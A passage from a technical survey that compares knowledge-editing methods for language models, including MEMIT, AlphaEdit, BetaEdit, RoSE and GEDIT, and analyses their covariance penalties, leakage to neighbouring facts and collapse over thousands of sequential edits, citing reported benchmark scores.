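Liu and colleagues describe this structure as low-rank, which is only loosely true, since it takes almost two thirds of the directions to reach 90% of the total in LLaMA-3-8B. The penalty for a change still varies greatly by direction. In LLaMA-3-8B, the last 5% of the total is spread over 3,022 directions, and the penalty for a change along an average one of them is nearly 290 times smaller than for an equal change along an average one of the top 21. In GPT-J, the penalty for a change along an average direction in the last 5% is over 7,800 times smaller than for one along the top direction.

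The rarely used directions are also the hardest to measure. ROME estimated C from 100,000 keys, about 16 times the number of entries in a GPT-2 XL key (6,400). Sampling error matters most for the smallest eigenvalues, which have the most influence on C⁻¹.

### Editability

Liu and colleagues use the same quantities to define editability, E = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ. A single edit delivers a fraction E/(1 + E) of the wanted change. For MEMIT, this follows from multiplying the update by the edited key and applying the Sherman–Morrison formula, an identity for the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term. With λ = 15,000, a key receives half of the wanted change when kᵀC⁻¹k = 15,000 (E = 1) and nine tenths when kᵀC⁻¹k = 135,000 (E = 9).

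The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the preservation set always equals the number of entries in the key, which gives a reference point for these values. In LLaMA-3-8B that number is 14,336, so an average Wikipedia key has an editability of 0.96 at MEMIT's usual strength, and a single layer would deliver only 49% of the change. MEMIT makes up much of the shortfall by editing several layers, with each layer's target including what the layers below it failed to deliver. If the layers' contributions add up, six layers with E = 1 deliver 77% of the change, and six layers with E = 9 deliver 98%.

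The quantity kᵀC⁻¹k is the squared distance of k from zero, scaled by how much keys usually vary in each direction. Bau and colleagues had already interpreted it in terms of probability. If keys followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C, half of kᵀC⁻¹k would be the drop in log probability from the mean to k, so the most editable keys would be the least probable.

Unusual subjects aren't the safest to edit. Liu and colleagues computed the editability of 10,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-J at a fixed strength. Edits with high editability usually succeeded but disturbed the answers about neighboring subjects much more than edits with low editability, which often failed and barely affected those answers. One reason is that a larger change to the output for the edited subject also changes the outputs for its neighbors more. Another may be that the neighbors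 of an unusual subject share its unusual directions, where the metric penalizes changes only lightly.

### Protecting the core more strictly

Liu and colleagues built an editor, GEDIT, on these measurements. It finds the main directions that account for a set share of the variation in the keys and forbids any change along them. At a share of 90%, this leaves 5,232 of the 14,336 directions in LLaMA-3-8B open to edits, where GEDIT applies a softer penalty. GEDIT combines this with the fixed editability described earlier.

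The main test was 10,000 CounterFact edits made one after another. On LLaMA-3-8B, AlphaEdit and HSE (a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits) ended with zero efficacy, generalization and specificity. GEDIT kept working, and the model's MMLU score fell from 62% before editing to 58% at the end, while competing editors brought it down to about 10% within a few thousand edits. Their drop of about fifty points is too large to be noise, but GEDIT's four-point drop could be, because the MMLU test used only 200 questions.

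The effect of the extra protection is clearer in the results after 5,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. One of the tests, SST, measures whether the model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and guessing scores 50%.

| | Efficacy | Specificity | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3% | 21.6% | 96.5% |
| HSE | 87.1% | 14.4% | 54.0% |
| GEDIT | 96.4% | 15.0% | 94.0% |

The two editors reduced specificity by almost the same amount, but the HSE model had almost lost the ability to classify reviews, while the GEDIT model had kept it.

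HSE collapsed partly because of its settings. On LLaMA-3-8B with CounterFact, it collapsed at every strength Liu and colleagues tried up to 20,000, but at 50,000 it did not collapse and had an efficacy of about 40%. The protected core also helps other editors, but it doesn't always prevent collapse. When Liu and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit, efficacy after 10,000 edits rose from zero to 77.8%. In HSE, it only delayed the collapse from 7,000 edits to 10,000.

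They also tracked the covariance penalty during these runs. Early in the LLaMA-3-8B run and late in the GPT-J run, GEDIT had changed the layer's output on the Wikipedia sample more than HSE had, yet its specificity was higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher specificity to the strict protection of the core. Whatever the cause, a smaller total effect on the sampled text, which is what MEMIT aims for, didn't mean less damage to neighboring facts.

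### What the metric makes cheap

An editor that uses C can make large changes with little penalty on inputs that are rare in its sample and use directions that other inputs don't. Computer code may be one example when the sample is Wikipedia. Choosing a different text, as Kwon and colleagues do in *Moir*, would change which inputs are exposed to these large changes.

The metric also underestimates changes that are small at the edited layer but matter further on. It adds up squared movement in all output directions equally, although the later layers may react strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) provide evidence of such differences in *SUIT*. For 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, they split the change that standard editors try to make to the model's internal vector into two parts. One lay in a plane spanned by two directions they had optimized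 to promote the new answer, and the other was everything else. The part in the plane had only 24% of the squared length, but on its own it gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the remaining 76%. The covariance metric would score the less effective part as about three times as large a change.

Another test for downstream harm is how well the edited model predicts ordinary text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares a rank-one update of ROME's kind with a method that writes the new association into a single spare unit of the layer. Bringing the new answer into the model's top ten raised the prediction loss on held-out text by 0.0681 nats (units of natural logarithm) with the rank-one update and by 0.0016 with the single-unit method. The standard version of ROME, which finds its value by gradient descent, brought the answer to first place with a specificity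 of 0.80, but raised the loss by 0.611 nats. An edit can evidently minimize the change measured by C and still make predictions much worse. The paper nevertheless calls the covariance term "the part of that method worth keeping".

### The key and the value also matter

C determines how an edit spreads from a given key, but the editor also has to choose that key and the value to write. Park and colleagues argue that these choices cause much of the collateral change. A name's key contains features specific to that name and features most names share, such as being a proper noun. An edit that responds to the shared features will also affect other names.

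Park and colleagues found the shared features by collecting the keys of 10,000 names and taking the directions in which those keys were jointly strongest. They measured how much of each edit's effect in LLaMA-3-8B passed through these directions. For MEMIT, the share was 28% on the edited prompts and 68% on prompts about neighboring subjects. MEMIT avoids common directions, but it probably still uses these because the ends of names make up a small part of Wikipedia text, so a direction can be common among names and still be fairly rare in C.

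SUIT removes the shared directions from the key before computing the update. The layer still receives the full key when the model runs, but the edit responds mainly to the part specific to the name. SUIT also restricts the change in value to a plane spanned by two directions, one meant to promote the new answer and one meant to suppress the old. The rest follows AlphaEdit's formula, so comparing the two methods tests the choice of key and value under the same preservation metric.

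Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B in batches of 100. They tested only facts the model had answered correctly before editing, so the unedited model has a specificity of 100%.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| AlphaEdit with SUIT's key | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
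| AlphaEdit with SUIT's value | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| SUIT (both) | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Changing the key accounts for nearly all of the gain in specificity. On its own, this change also makes the edit less likely to carry over to paraphrases, but adding the new value more than makes up for that loss. Removing too much from the key can weaken the edit, because some of the shared directions also help produce the new answer. As Park and colleagues removed more of these directions, specificity kept rising, but beyond a certain point efficacy and generalization fell.

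## RoSE: replacing the covariance with equal weights

MEMIT uses C to keep edits away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that this backfires when an editor changes several facts about one subject. Their editor, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix, so that change in every direction costs the same:

Δ = RKᵀ(I + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

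Two facts about one subject, such as a company's new chief executive and its new headquarters, share a key but need different values. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) resolves the conflict by searching for a single value vector that makes the model answer both prompts correctly. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) introduces S2RKE, a benchmark for such cases with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact.

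MEMIT-Merge works well when the test prompt has the same form as the edited sentence. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu, Si and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.2% for S2RKE statements but only 75.5% when they asked for the same facts through instructions and questions. In one test, they wrote four false facts about Imo State, Nigeria, into the model, including that it lies in Merthyr Tydfil, Wales. When they asked where Imo State was, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge output "Poland".

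### Tolerance radius and activation deviation

Liu, Si and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two lengths at the edited layer's output.

The tolerance radius is the greatest length of random noise that the optimized value vector reliably withstands over ten trials. The vector withstands the noise if the model still gives the new answer to the original prompt with a probability of at least 0.9 after the noise is added.

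The activation deviation is how far a reworded prompt moves the edit's contribution to the output. It equals ‖Δ(k̃ − k)‖, where k is the edited key and k̃ is the key for the same subject in the reworded prompt. The RoSE paper hypothesizes that an edit carries over to the new wording only if the deviation is no larger than the radius, and it measures both on 200 S2RKE samples.

| Average | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
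|---|---|---|
| Radius, isolated edits | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Radius, several facts about one subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity | 17.4 | 2.2 |

The radius shrinks because one value vector now has to produce several answers. The gradients for the different facts are almost at right angles, so few vectors work for every fact.

On Qwen, replacing C with the identity brings the average deviation below the radius. On Llama, the deviation stays above the radius, so by the paper's criterion the replacement alone shouldn't be enough.

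The criterion is also rough. For a single edited key, the deviation points along the residual, the direction that separates the new answer from the old one. A shift in that direction probably does more damage than random noise of the same length, because most random noise in a space of thousands of dimensions falls in directions that hardly affect the answer.

For a single key, the deviation re-expresses the leakage fraction. If a fraction f of the change reaches the reworded prompt, the deviation is |1 − f| times the length of the change at the edited key. The fraction should be close to one for a rewording and close to zero for another subject.

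### How C⁻¹ magnifies a small difference

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the subject's key very much. On Qwen, the subject's keys from differently worded prompts about the same fact had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92. For two keys of equal length, a cosine of 0.9 still means they differ by about 45% of that length. Liu, Si and colleagues blame C⁻¹ for magnifying the part of this difference that lies along rare directions.

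A layer with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let C = diag(100, 1), so that the first coordinate is common and the second rare. The edited key is (10, 1), and a rewording changes it to (10, 0.5). An exact isotropic edit delivers 100.5/101 of the change to the reworded prompt, a loss of half a percent. For the covariance edit, C⁻¹k = (0.1, 1), and the fraction is 1.5/2, a loss of 25%. The covariance edit loses more because it gives the rare coordinate more weight in identifying the subject, and the rewording halves that coordinate.

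If the rewording halves the common coordinate instead, the covariance edit still produces 75% of the change, while the isotropic edit produces only about half. So whether C⁻¹ does harm depends on the directions in which rewording moves real keys.

The paper's mathematical argument doesn't settle this. It assumes that k̃ − k is orthogonal to the edited keys under the C⁻¹ weighting, so that KᵀC⁻¹(k̃ − k) is about zero. But then Δ(k̃ − k) is about zero too, and the deviation would vanish instead of growing. The measurements are better evidence, and they show a modest effect. The deviation with C is 1.5 times that with the identity on Qwen and 1.2 times on Llama, although C can penalize some directions hundreds or thousands of times more than others.

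*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that overlaps weighted by C⁻¹ are fragile. In LLaMA-2, rephrasing the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally reduced the weighted overlap from 1.0 to less than 0.4, and ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61%. Without the same overlaps computed with the identity matrix, we can't tell how much of this drop comes from C⁻¹ rather than the change of name.

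As a remedy, they kept C and trained a small add-on module to move the keys of rephrased subjects toward the edited key. On rephrasings not used in training, ROME's success rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, and specificity fell from 96.1% to 94.6%.

### Is the covariance redundant?

In the two-input example, the isotropic edit's robustness to rewording comes with a larger unwanted change to another input. It delivers 99% of the change to the input (10, 0), which shares only the common coordinate with the subject, while the covariance edit delivers 50%.

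Liu, Si and colleagues reply that the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal in real models. The average cosine between subjects' keys was 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama, and it stayed low in the neighboring layers and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If k · x is already close to zero for every other subject x, an isotropic edit barely affects those subjects, and C is redundant.

The paper reports one exception: for closely related subjects, such as the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16, the cosine rises to about 0.5. After an edit that credited Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16, the model's output also credited him with releasing the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, so C didn't help here.

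An average cosine near zero does not by itself show that most keys are nearly orthogonal, because large positive and negative overlaps can cancel. The result may also depend on the layer. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared the keys of 128 subjects in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal after weighting by C⁻¹, but the unweighted keys showed no such tendency. Editors work in earlier layers, so both findings can be correct, but if they are, near-orthogonal keys are not a general property of these models.

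A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only subject names. Orthogonality between Imo State and Bavaria is no evidence about computer code, arithmetic or other languages, which pass through the same matrix. The effect on an input also depends on its vector's length. An input with a cosine of only 0.04 to the edited key receives 40% of the change if its vector is ten times as long as the key.

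The covariance matrix allows a broader check because it covers every kind of token in the Wikipedia sample. For an exact isotropic edit, the average squared leakage fraction over the sample is kᵀCk/(kᵀk)². For an average key, this is about tr(C²)/(tr C)², which one can estimate from the spectra in the previous section. The covariance edit's average is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k), or about one divided by the number of entries in the key. The table lists the square roots of these averages as typical leakage.

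| | LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Typical leakage, isotropic edit | 2.5% | 12% |
| Typical leakage, covariance edit | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Isotropic edits until leakage adds up to one full change | about 1,500 | about 66 |
| Covariance edits until leakage adds up to one full change | about 14,000 | about 16,000 |

The last two rows assume the edits have equally large residuals in unrelated directions. Subject names aren't average tokens either, so these are only rough estimates. They suggest that C adds little protection for a few edits to LLaMA-3-8B but a lot over thousands, and that it becomes important after far fewer edits in GPT-J.

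An isotropic penalty does little to discourage small weight changes along directions that nearly every input uses. The edit is proportional to the key, so it is largest where the key is largest. In GPT-J, an average key has about a tenth of its squared length along a single direction, so an isotropic edit puts about a tenth of its squared size there too. This pushes every input that uses the direction slightly toward the new answer. A short factual answer may well stay correct, but a long calculation or program has many more tokens at which the push can cause an error, so tests on neighboring facts could easily miss the damage.

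### The change in strength

Liu, Si and colleagues didn't match the regularization strength when they replaced C with the identity. MEMIT usually multiplies C by 15,000, a value *AnyEdit++* (2026) also uses. RoSE uses the identity with no multiplier, which the paper presents as an advantage because it leaves nothing to tune. The two penalties have the same average size only if the average eigenvalue of C is 1/15,000, and the paper doesn't report that eigenvalue.

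This matters because a change in strength alone can produce much of the reported pattern. When Meng and colleagues lowered MEMIT's strength, efficacy and generalization rose and specificity fell. RoSE differs from MEMIT-Merge in the same way, although its loss of specificity is small.

The deviation has the same problem because it grows with the size of the edit. With the identity in place of the covariance, a single key receives a fraction ‖k‖²/(1 + ‖k‖²) of the wanted change, so short keys get weak edits and small deviations. A fairer comparison would choose the two strengths so that both edits make the same change at the edited key.

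### Editing results

RoSE also changes how the editor finds the value vector, by averaging the gradients over eight phrasings of each fact in different linguistic forms. This raises the tolerance radius on Qwen from 23.3 to more than 27. The main test uses instructions to elicit the edited facts.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
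| | MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% |
| | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| | RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 22.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| | MEMIT | 35.9% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| | RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Removing either the identity matrix or the averaging from RoSE lowers efficacy and generalization, but both reduced versions still do better than MEMIT-Merge. The identity matrix therefore seems to help, though the doubt about strength remains. Some of RoSE's lead over MEMIT-Merge comes from optimizing the value on varied phrasings, which MEMIT-Merge doesn't do.

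With the original statements as prompts, the two editors perform almost equally. RoSE has an efficacy of 98.9% and a specificity of 71.9%, compared with 99.2% and 72.0% for MEMIT-Merge. RoSE's generalization is five points higher.

Liu, Si and colleagues also built a harder test from seven long conversations. The editor writes facts about a speaker into the model, which must then answer questions without seeing the conversation. On Qwen, RoSE scored 21.9% for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 15.9% for MEMIT-Merge and 11.3% for the unedited model.

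The stable specificity is weak evidence that C is redundant, because these batches contain only a few facts about one subject, and at that scale the estimates above predict little leakage with or without C. In longer runs on Llama, RoSE's combined score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. On Qwen, it was still 64.9% after 40 edits. The paper reports no scores for arithmetic, programming or general knowledge, where broad, faint changes would be most likely to show.

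### Keeping both penalties

RLSEdit, the soft recursive least-squares editor by Wang and colleagues, doesn't choose between the two metrics. If Δ is the total change since the original weights, it minimizes

Σᵢ‖(W + Δ)Kᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖Δ‖² + μ²‖ΔK₀‖².

The sum runs over all edits so far, and K₀ holds the anchor keys, taken from the preservation set. The isotropic and anchor penalties together form a single metric whose input-side matrix is λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ. The isotropic part sets a minimum penalty for every direction, which limits how much the inverse can amplify rare directions.

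In the two-input example, adding 10 times the identity to C raises the share of the change that the reworded prompt (10, 0.5) receives from 75% to 95%. It also raises the share for the input (10, 0), which has only the common coordinate, from 50% to 91%. A higher minimum penalty thus makes the edit more robust to this rewording but also makes it leak more.

Wang and colleagues tested RLSEdit on 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, it reached an efficacy of 89.9% and a specificity of 60.6%, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. Early edits degraded more than late ones, and efficacy on the first 500 edits was 71.2% at the end of the run.

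RLSEdit also preserved general abilities better than its competitors on tests of language understanding, knowledge, arithmetic and programming. AlphaEdit's scores dropped sharply after about 8,000 edits. One programming task was to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. After 4,000 edits, the AlphaEdit model used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and after 10,000 its output was unusable. The RLSEdit model still solved the task.

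RLSEdit can do well without the isotropic penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues removed the penalty by setting λ to zero, and efficacy still reached 94.5%. AlphaEdit did about as well on that model, with 94.1% efficacy and slightly higher specificity.

The Llama-3-8B experiments used both penalties, with λ = 3 and μ = 20,000, so the scores don't separate their effects. At least one penalty is necessary. Without either, the first batch of 100 edits constrains at most 100 of the model's 14,336 input directions, and nothing determines the weights along the rest.

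## AlphaEdit: confining edits to directions the sampled text barely uses

A better fit to the new facts can outweigh any penalty on disturbing the preservation set. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by replacing the penalty with a constraint, which is meant to limit weight changes to directions that the sampled text doesn't use. If no sampled key has any component along those directions, an edit of any size leaves the layer's outputs on the sample unchanged.

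### The algorithm

Four steps prepare the model once, before any edit:

1. Run 100,000 samples of Wikipedia through the model, record the keys K₀ at the chosen layer and compute C.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared component of the sampled keys along it.
3. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies above a threshold. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01, but their released code uses 0.02, as do Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*.
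4. Put the remaining eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix Û and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that lies along the discarded directions.

(Fang and colleagues write the matrix as K₀K₀ᵀ, which differs from C only by a constant factor.)

For each batch of edits, AlphaEdit then minimizes

‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The first term fits the new facts. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. The third is an isotropic penalty that keeps the solution stable. The editor adds this matrix to the weights:

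ΔP = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

AlphaEdit drops the term for the preservation set because the projector is supposed to make it unnecessary. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output on every sampled key does not change.

For a single edit with no earlier ones, the update is r kᵀP / (λ + kᵀPk). The output at another input x then changes by kᵀPx / kᵀPk times the change at the edited key. This ratio is ordinary geometric overlap, computed only in the permitted directions. The preservation metric thus puts an infinite penalty on changes along the discarded directions and the same finite penalty on changes along all others. If P were the identity and λ were 1, the formula would be RoSE's.

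### The original results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequential batches of 100.

| Model | Specificity before editing | MEMIT, efficacy | MEMIT, specificity | AlphaEdit, efficacy | AlphaEdit, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 89.5% | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 98.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 94.7% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 66.4% |

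The AlphaEdit paper also reports results on six tests of language understanding and general knowledge. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's scores stayed at the original level through 3,000 edits, while those of competing editors were close to zero after 2,000. In one example, the edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When prompted for directions there, one model edited with MEMIT only repeated the word "Romania". Models edited with AlphaEdit gave fluent travel advice, although one called the Italian city of Bari the capital of Romania.

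AlphaEdit clearly did better than MEMIT, but these results don't show that the projector was responsible. AlphaEdit also replaces MEMIT's covariance penalty with an isotropic one, and either change could have helped.

Neighboring facts also changed, with specificity falling by 8 to 22 points. Specificity did not fall for LLaMA3-8B on ZsRE, which tests it with random questions. The collateral change measured by these scores is therefore concentrated near the edited facts.

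### Why the ban is not exact

Liu and colleagues point out in *BetaEdit* that C typically has full rank, so for every direction, at least one sampled key has a nonzero component along it. A LLaMA-3-8B key has 14,336 entries, and the Wikipedia sample supplies many more keys than that. When C has full rank, its exact null space contains only the zero vector, so strictly confining edits to it would rule out every edit.

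The threshold makes editing possible by counting a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.02, which is a generous definition. Yang and colleagues found only a few dozen directions above the threshold in a layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the GEDIT paper's spectrum for LLaMA-3-8B, even the top 375 directions account for only 30% of C's total. If the two layers are similar, the directions that AlphaEdit leaves open together carry at least 70% of the text's total activity, even though the text barely uses any one of them.

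We can work out how much change the threshold lets through. Let τ be the threshold on the eigenvalues of C. An update confined to the permitted directions satisfies

tr(ΔCΔᵀ) ≤ τ‖Δ‖².

The left side is the average squared change in output over the preservation set. With τ = 0.02, the typical change can be as large as 0.14 times the size of Δ. A limit that grows with the size of the edit has therefore replaced the guarantee of no change.

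AlphaEdit also does not favor the less-used directions among those with eigenvalues below the threshold. It penalizes a weight change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.019 as much as an equal change along one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001, although the first produces 190 times the squared change on the sampled text.

Liu and colleagues measured the total change in output on K₀, which they call knowledge leakage, during 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. Unlike AlphaEdit, MEMIT penalizes this quantity, which makes the result less surprising.

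### BetaEdit's remedy

BetaEdit restores the missing penalty inside the permitted directions:

Δ = RKᵀP(λ₂I + (KKᵀ + C₊)P)⁻¹, with C₊ = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ.

λ₁ sets how heavily leakage is penalized, and λ₂ sets the strength of the isotropic penalty. BetaEdit also recomputes the projector from C₊ instead of C every 1,000 edits, so that it excludes directions used by earlier edits too.

Liu and colleagues tested the editors on 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. All three editors in the table protect earlier edits in some way. The scores come from LLaMA3-8B and use the stricter rule, which counts only the most likely answer.

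| | Efficacy, 5,000 edits | Specificity, 5,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Specificity, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3% | 21.6% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 15.1% | 73.2% | 10.2% |

AlphaEdit failed before MEMIT here, the reverse of the original result. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit still had 82.6% efficacy after 10,000 edits, compared with 27.2% for MEMIT and 86.0% for BetaEdit. Removing either part of BetaEdit's remedy brought efficacy on LLaMA3-8B to zero within 5,000 edits, but lowered efficacy on GPT-J by less than five points even after 10,000.

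BetaEdit avoids collapse, but it doesn't leave the model unchanged. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score was 57.4%, close to the 59.0% it had after 5,000, but specificity was less than half its original value. Recomputing the projector also leaves fewer directions open to later edits. If 10,000 edits had independent keys and each closed one more direction, about 4,300 of the 14,336 directions in LLaMA3-8B would remain.

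### The theorem on cumulative weight change

In one comparison on LLaMA3-8B, protecting earlier edits also helped preserve the model's knowledge of school and university subjects, which MMLU tests. After 2,000 edits, the model had an MMLU score of 59.8% and an efficacy of 95.6% with this protection, and 10.0% and 0% without it. It isn't obvious why protecting a list of edited facts should preserve this broader knowledge.

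Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a theorem about the sum of all updates. Let Δₜ be the update at step t when the editor ignores earlier edits, and Δₜ′ the update when it protects them. For any number of edits T greater than one,

‖Δ₁′ + … + Δ_T′‖ < ‖Δ₁ + … + Δ_T‖.

The idea of the proof is that protecting old keys steers each new update away from directions that earlier updates used. Without this protection, edits with overlapping keys repeatedly push the weights along the shared directions, and these changes add up.

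The theorem assumes that updates don't conflict, meaning that multiplying any two updates entry by entry and adding the products never gives a negative number. Updates that partly cancel each other would violate this assumption.

The theorem compares two totals without bounding either, and these totals measure the size of the weight change, not the change in behavior. But a smaller total lowers the upper bound τ‖Δ‖² on AlphaEdit's leakage, so the theorem gives a plausible reason why the rest of the model benefits.

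Other ways of keeping the total weight change small worked less well. Liu and colleagues doubled MEMIT's regularization strength, and in a separate run had it protect the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of the subjects it had edited. Both reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful. Which keys are protected therefore matters, in addition to the extra regularization that protecting them provides.

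The assumption about conflicts fails when several edits concern one subject. It also fails when the editor takes its key from the last word of the prompt, because many prompts end in the same word, such as "is". After 300 edits on LLaMA3-8B, efficacy was 54.7% with keys from the last word and 96.8% with keys from the subject. With keys from the last word, efficacy fell to zero after 2,000 edits.

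### Removing the projector

Yang and colleagues, whose own editor weights each parameter by its effect on predictions, tested how much the projector P contributes to AlphaEdit's performance. They found that P is almost the identity matrix at the default threshold, as one would expect if it removes only a few dozen directions. When they disabled P on Llama-3-8B, efficacy, generalization and specificity stayed nearly the same over most of the regularization strengths they tried.

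The regularization strength λ matters much more, but mainly when it is very low, because the updates then grow out of control. At 0.0001, the size of the updates still spiked occasionally, and from 0.001 upward it stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than 1.6 points on each of three models, so the exact strength evidently matters little for these scores once it is high enough to keep the updates bounded.

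The projector may still have a small effect. As a control for their own method, Yang and colleagues ran an editor with an isotropic penalty at a strength of 0.001, which amounts to AlphaEdit without the projector. Its specificity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 72.2%, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same strength. The difference is probably not chance, because specificity varied by only about 0.3 points when they repeated AlphaEdit's main test with three random orders of edits.

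The projector may also have benefits that edit scores miss, because it blocks edits along the few dozen directions that inputs use most, where an isotropic editor slightly disturbs the output for nearly every input. The ablation doesn't show whether the projector helps with arithmetic or code.

Lowering the threshold excludes more directions from the edit. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. They conclude that the excluded directions also contain information necessary for the edit. Ikram and colleagues also consider AlphaEdit's constraint too restrictive.

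Part of the gain in specificity may come from weaker edits. A single edit produces the fraction kᵀPk / (λ + kᵀPk) of the wanted change, and a stricter projector makes kᵀPk smaller.

In long runs, stricter protection can improve both scores, because an edit that leaves the rest of the model working makes later edits possible. For example, GEDIT's protected core kept AlphaEdit from collapsing over 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. A run of 1,000 edits may be too short to show this benefit.

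In another comparison, from 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, Sugawara and Okada measured how much of each editor's total update lay outside AlphaEdit's permitted directions. For AlphaEdit, it was zero to within numerical precision. For MEMIT, the part outside had 26.6% of the update's length. Staying within the permitted directions gave neighboring facts no extra protection, as specificity was 64.43% for AlphaEdit and 64.42% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit did write more of the facts, with an efficacy of 97.1% compared with MEMIT's 90.8%.

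### Reproduction and longer runs

Suresh and Hariharan ran the released AlphaEdit code on the three original models. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores were all within 1.1 points of the published ones. They also reproduced the damage to neighboring facts, with specificity on Llama3-8B falling from 89.5% to 69.0%.

They then extended the runs to 10,000 edits and added a smaller Llama model. These scores use CounterFact's original two-answer rule, so a model that favors neither answer would score about 50%.

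| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 | Efficacy, 5,000 | Efficacy, 10,000 | Specificity, 2,000 | Specificity, 5,000 | Specificity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 66.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 66.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

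The scores at 5,000 edits are suspicious because all four models are at chance level there, and GPT-J then recovers almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation, but other experiments make an artifact more likely. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% efficacy for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under a stricter rule. Sugawara and Okada's 97.1% on GPT-2 XL also came after 5,000 edits, but they made all the edits in a single round, which may do less damage than a long sequence of batches.

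The evidence for a decline on Llama3-8B is stronger because scores also fell on tests that don't involve the edited facts. Several of the language test scores dropped steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits, before these declines appeared.

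Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The F1 score can't show whether the edited model answers more unsafe requests or refuses more harmless ones, and these problems would need different remedies. The other models scored low from early on, so their flat curves are weak evidence that editing preserved their refusal behavior.

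### Newer models and incoherent text

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On two other recent models it failed.

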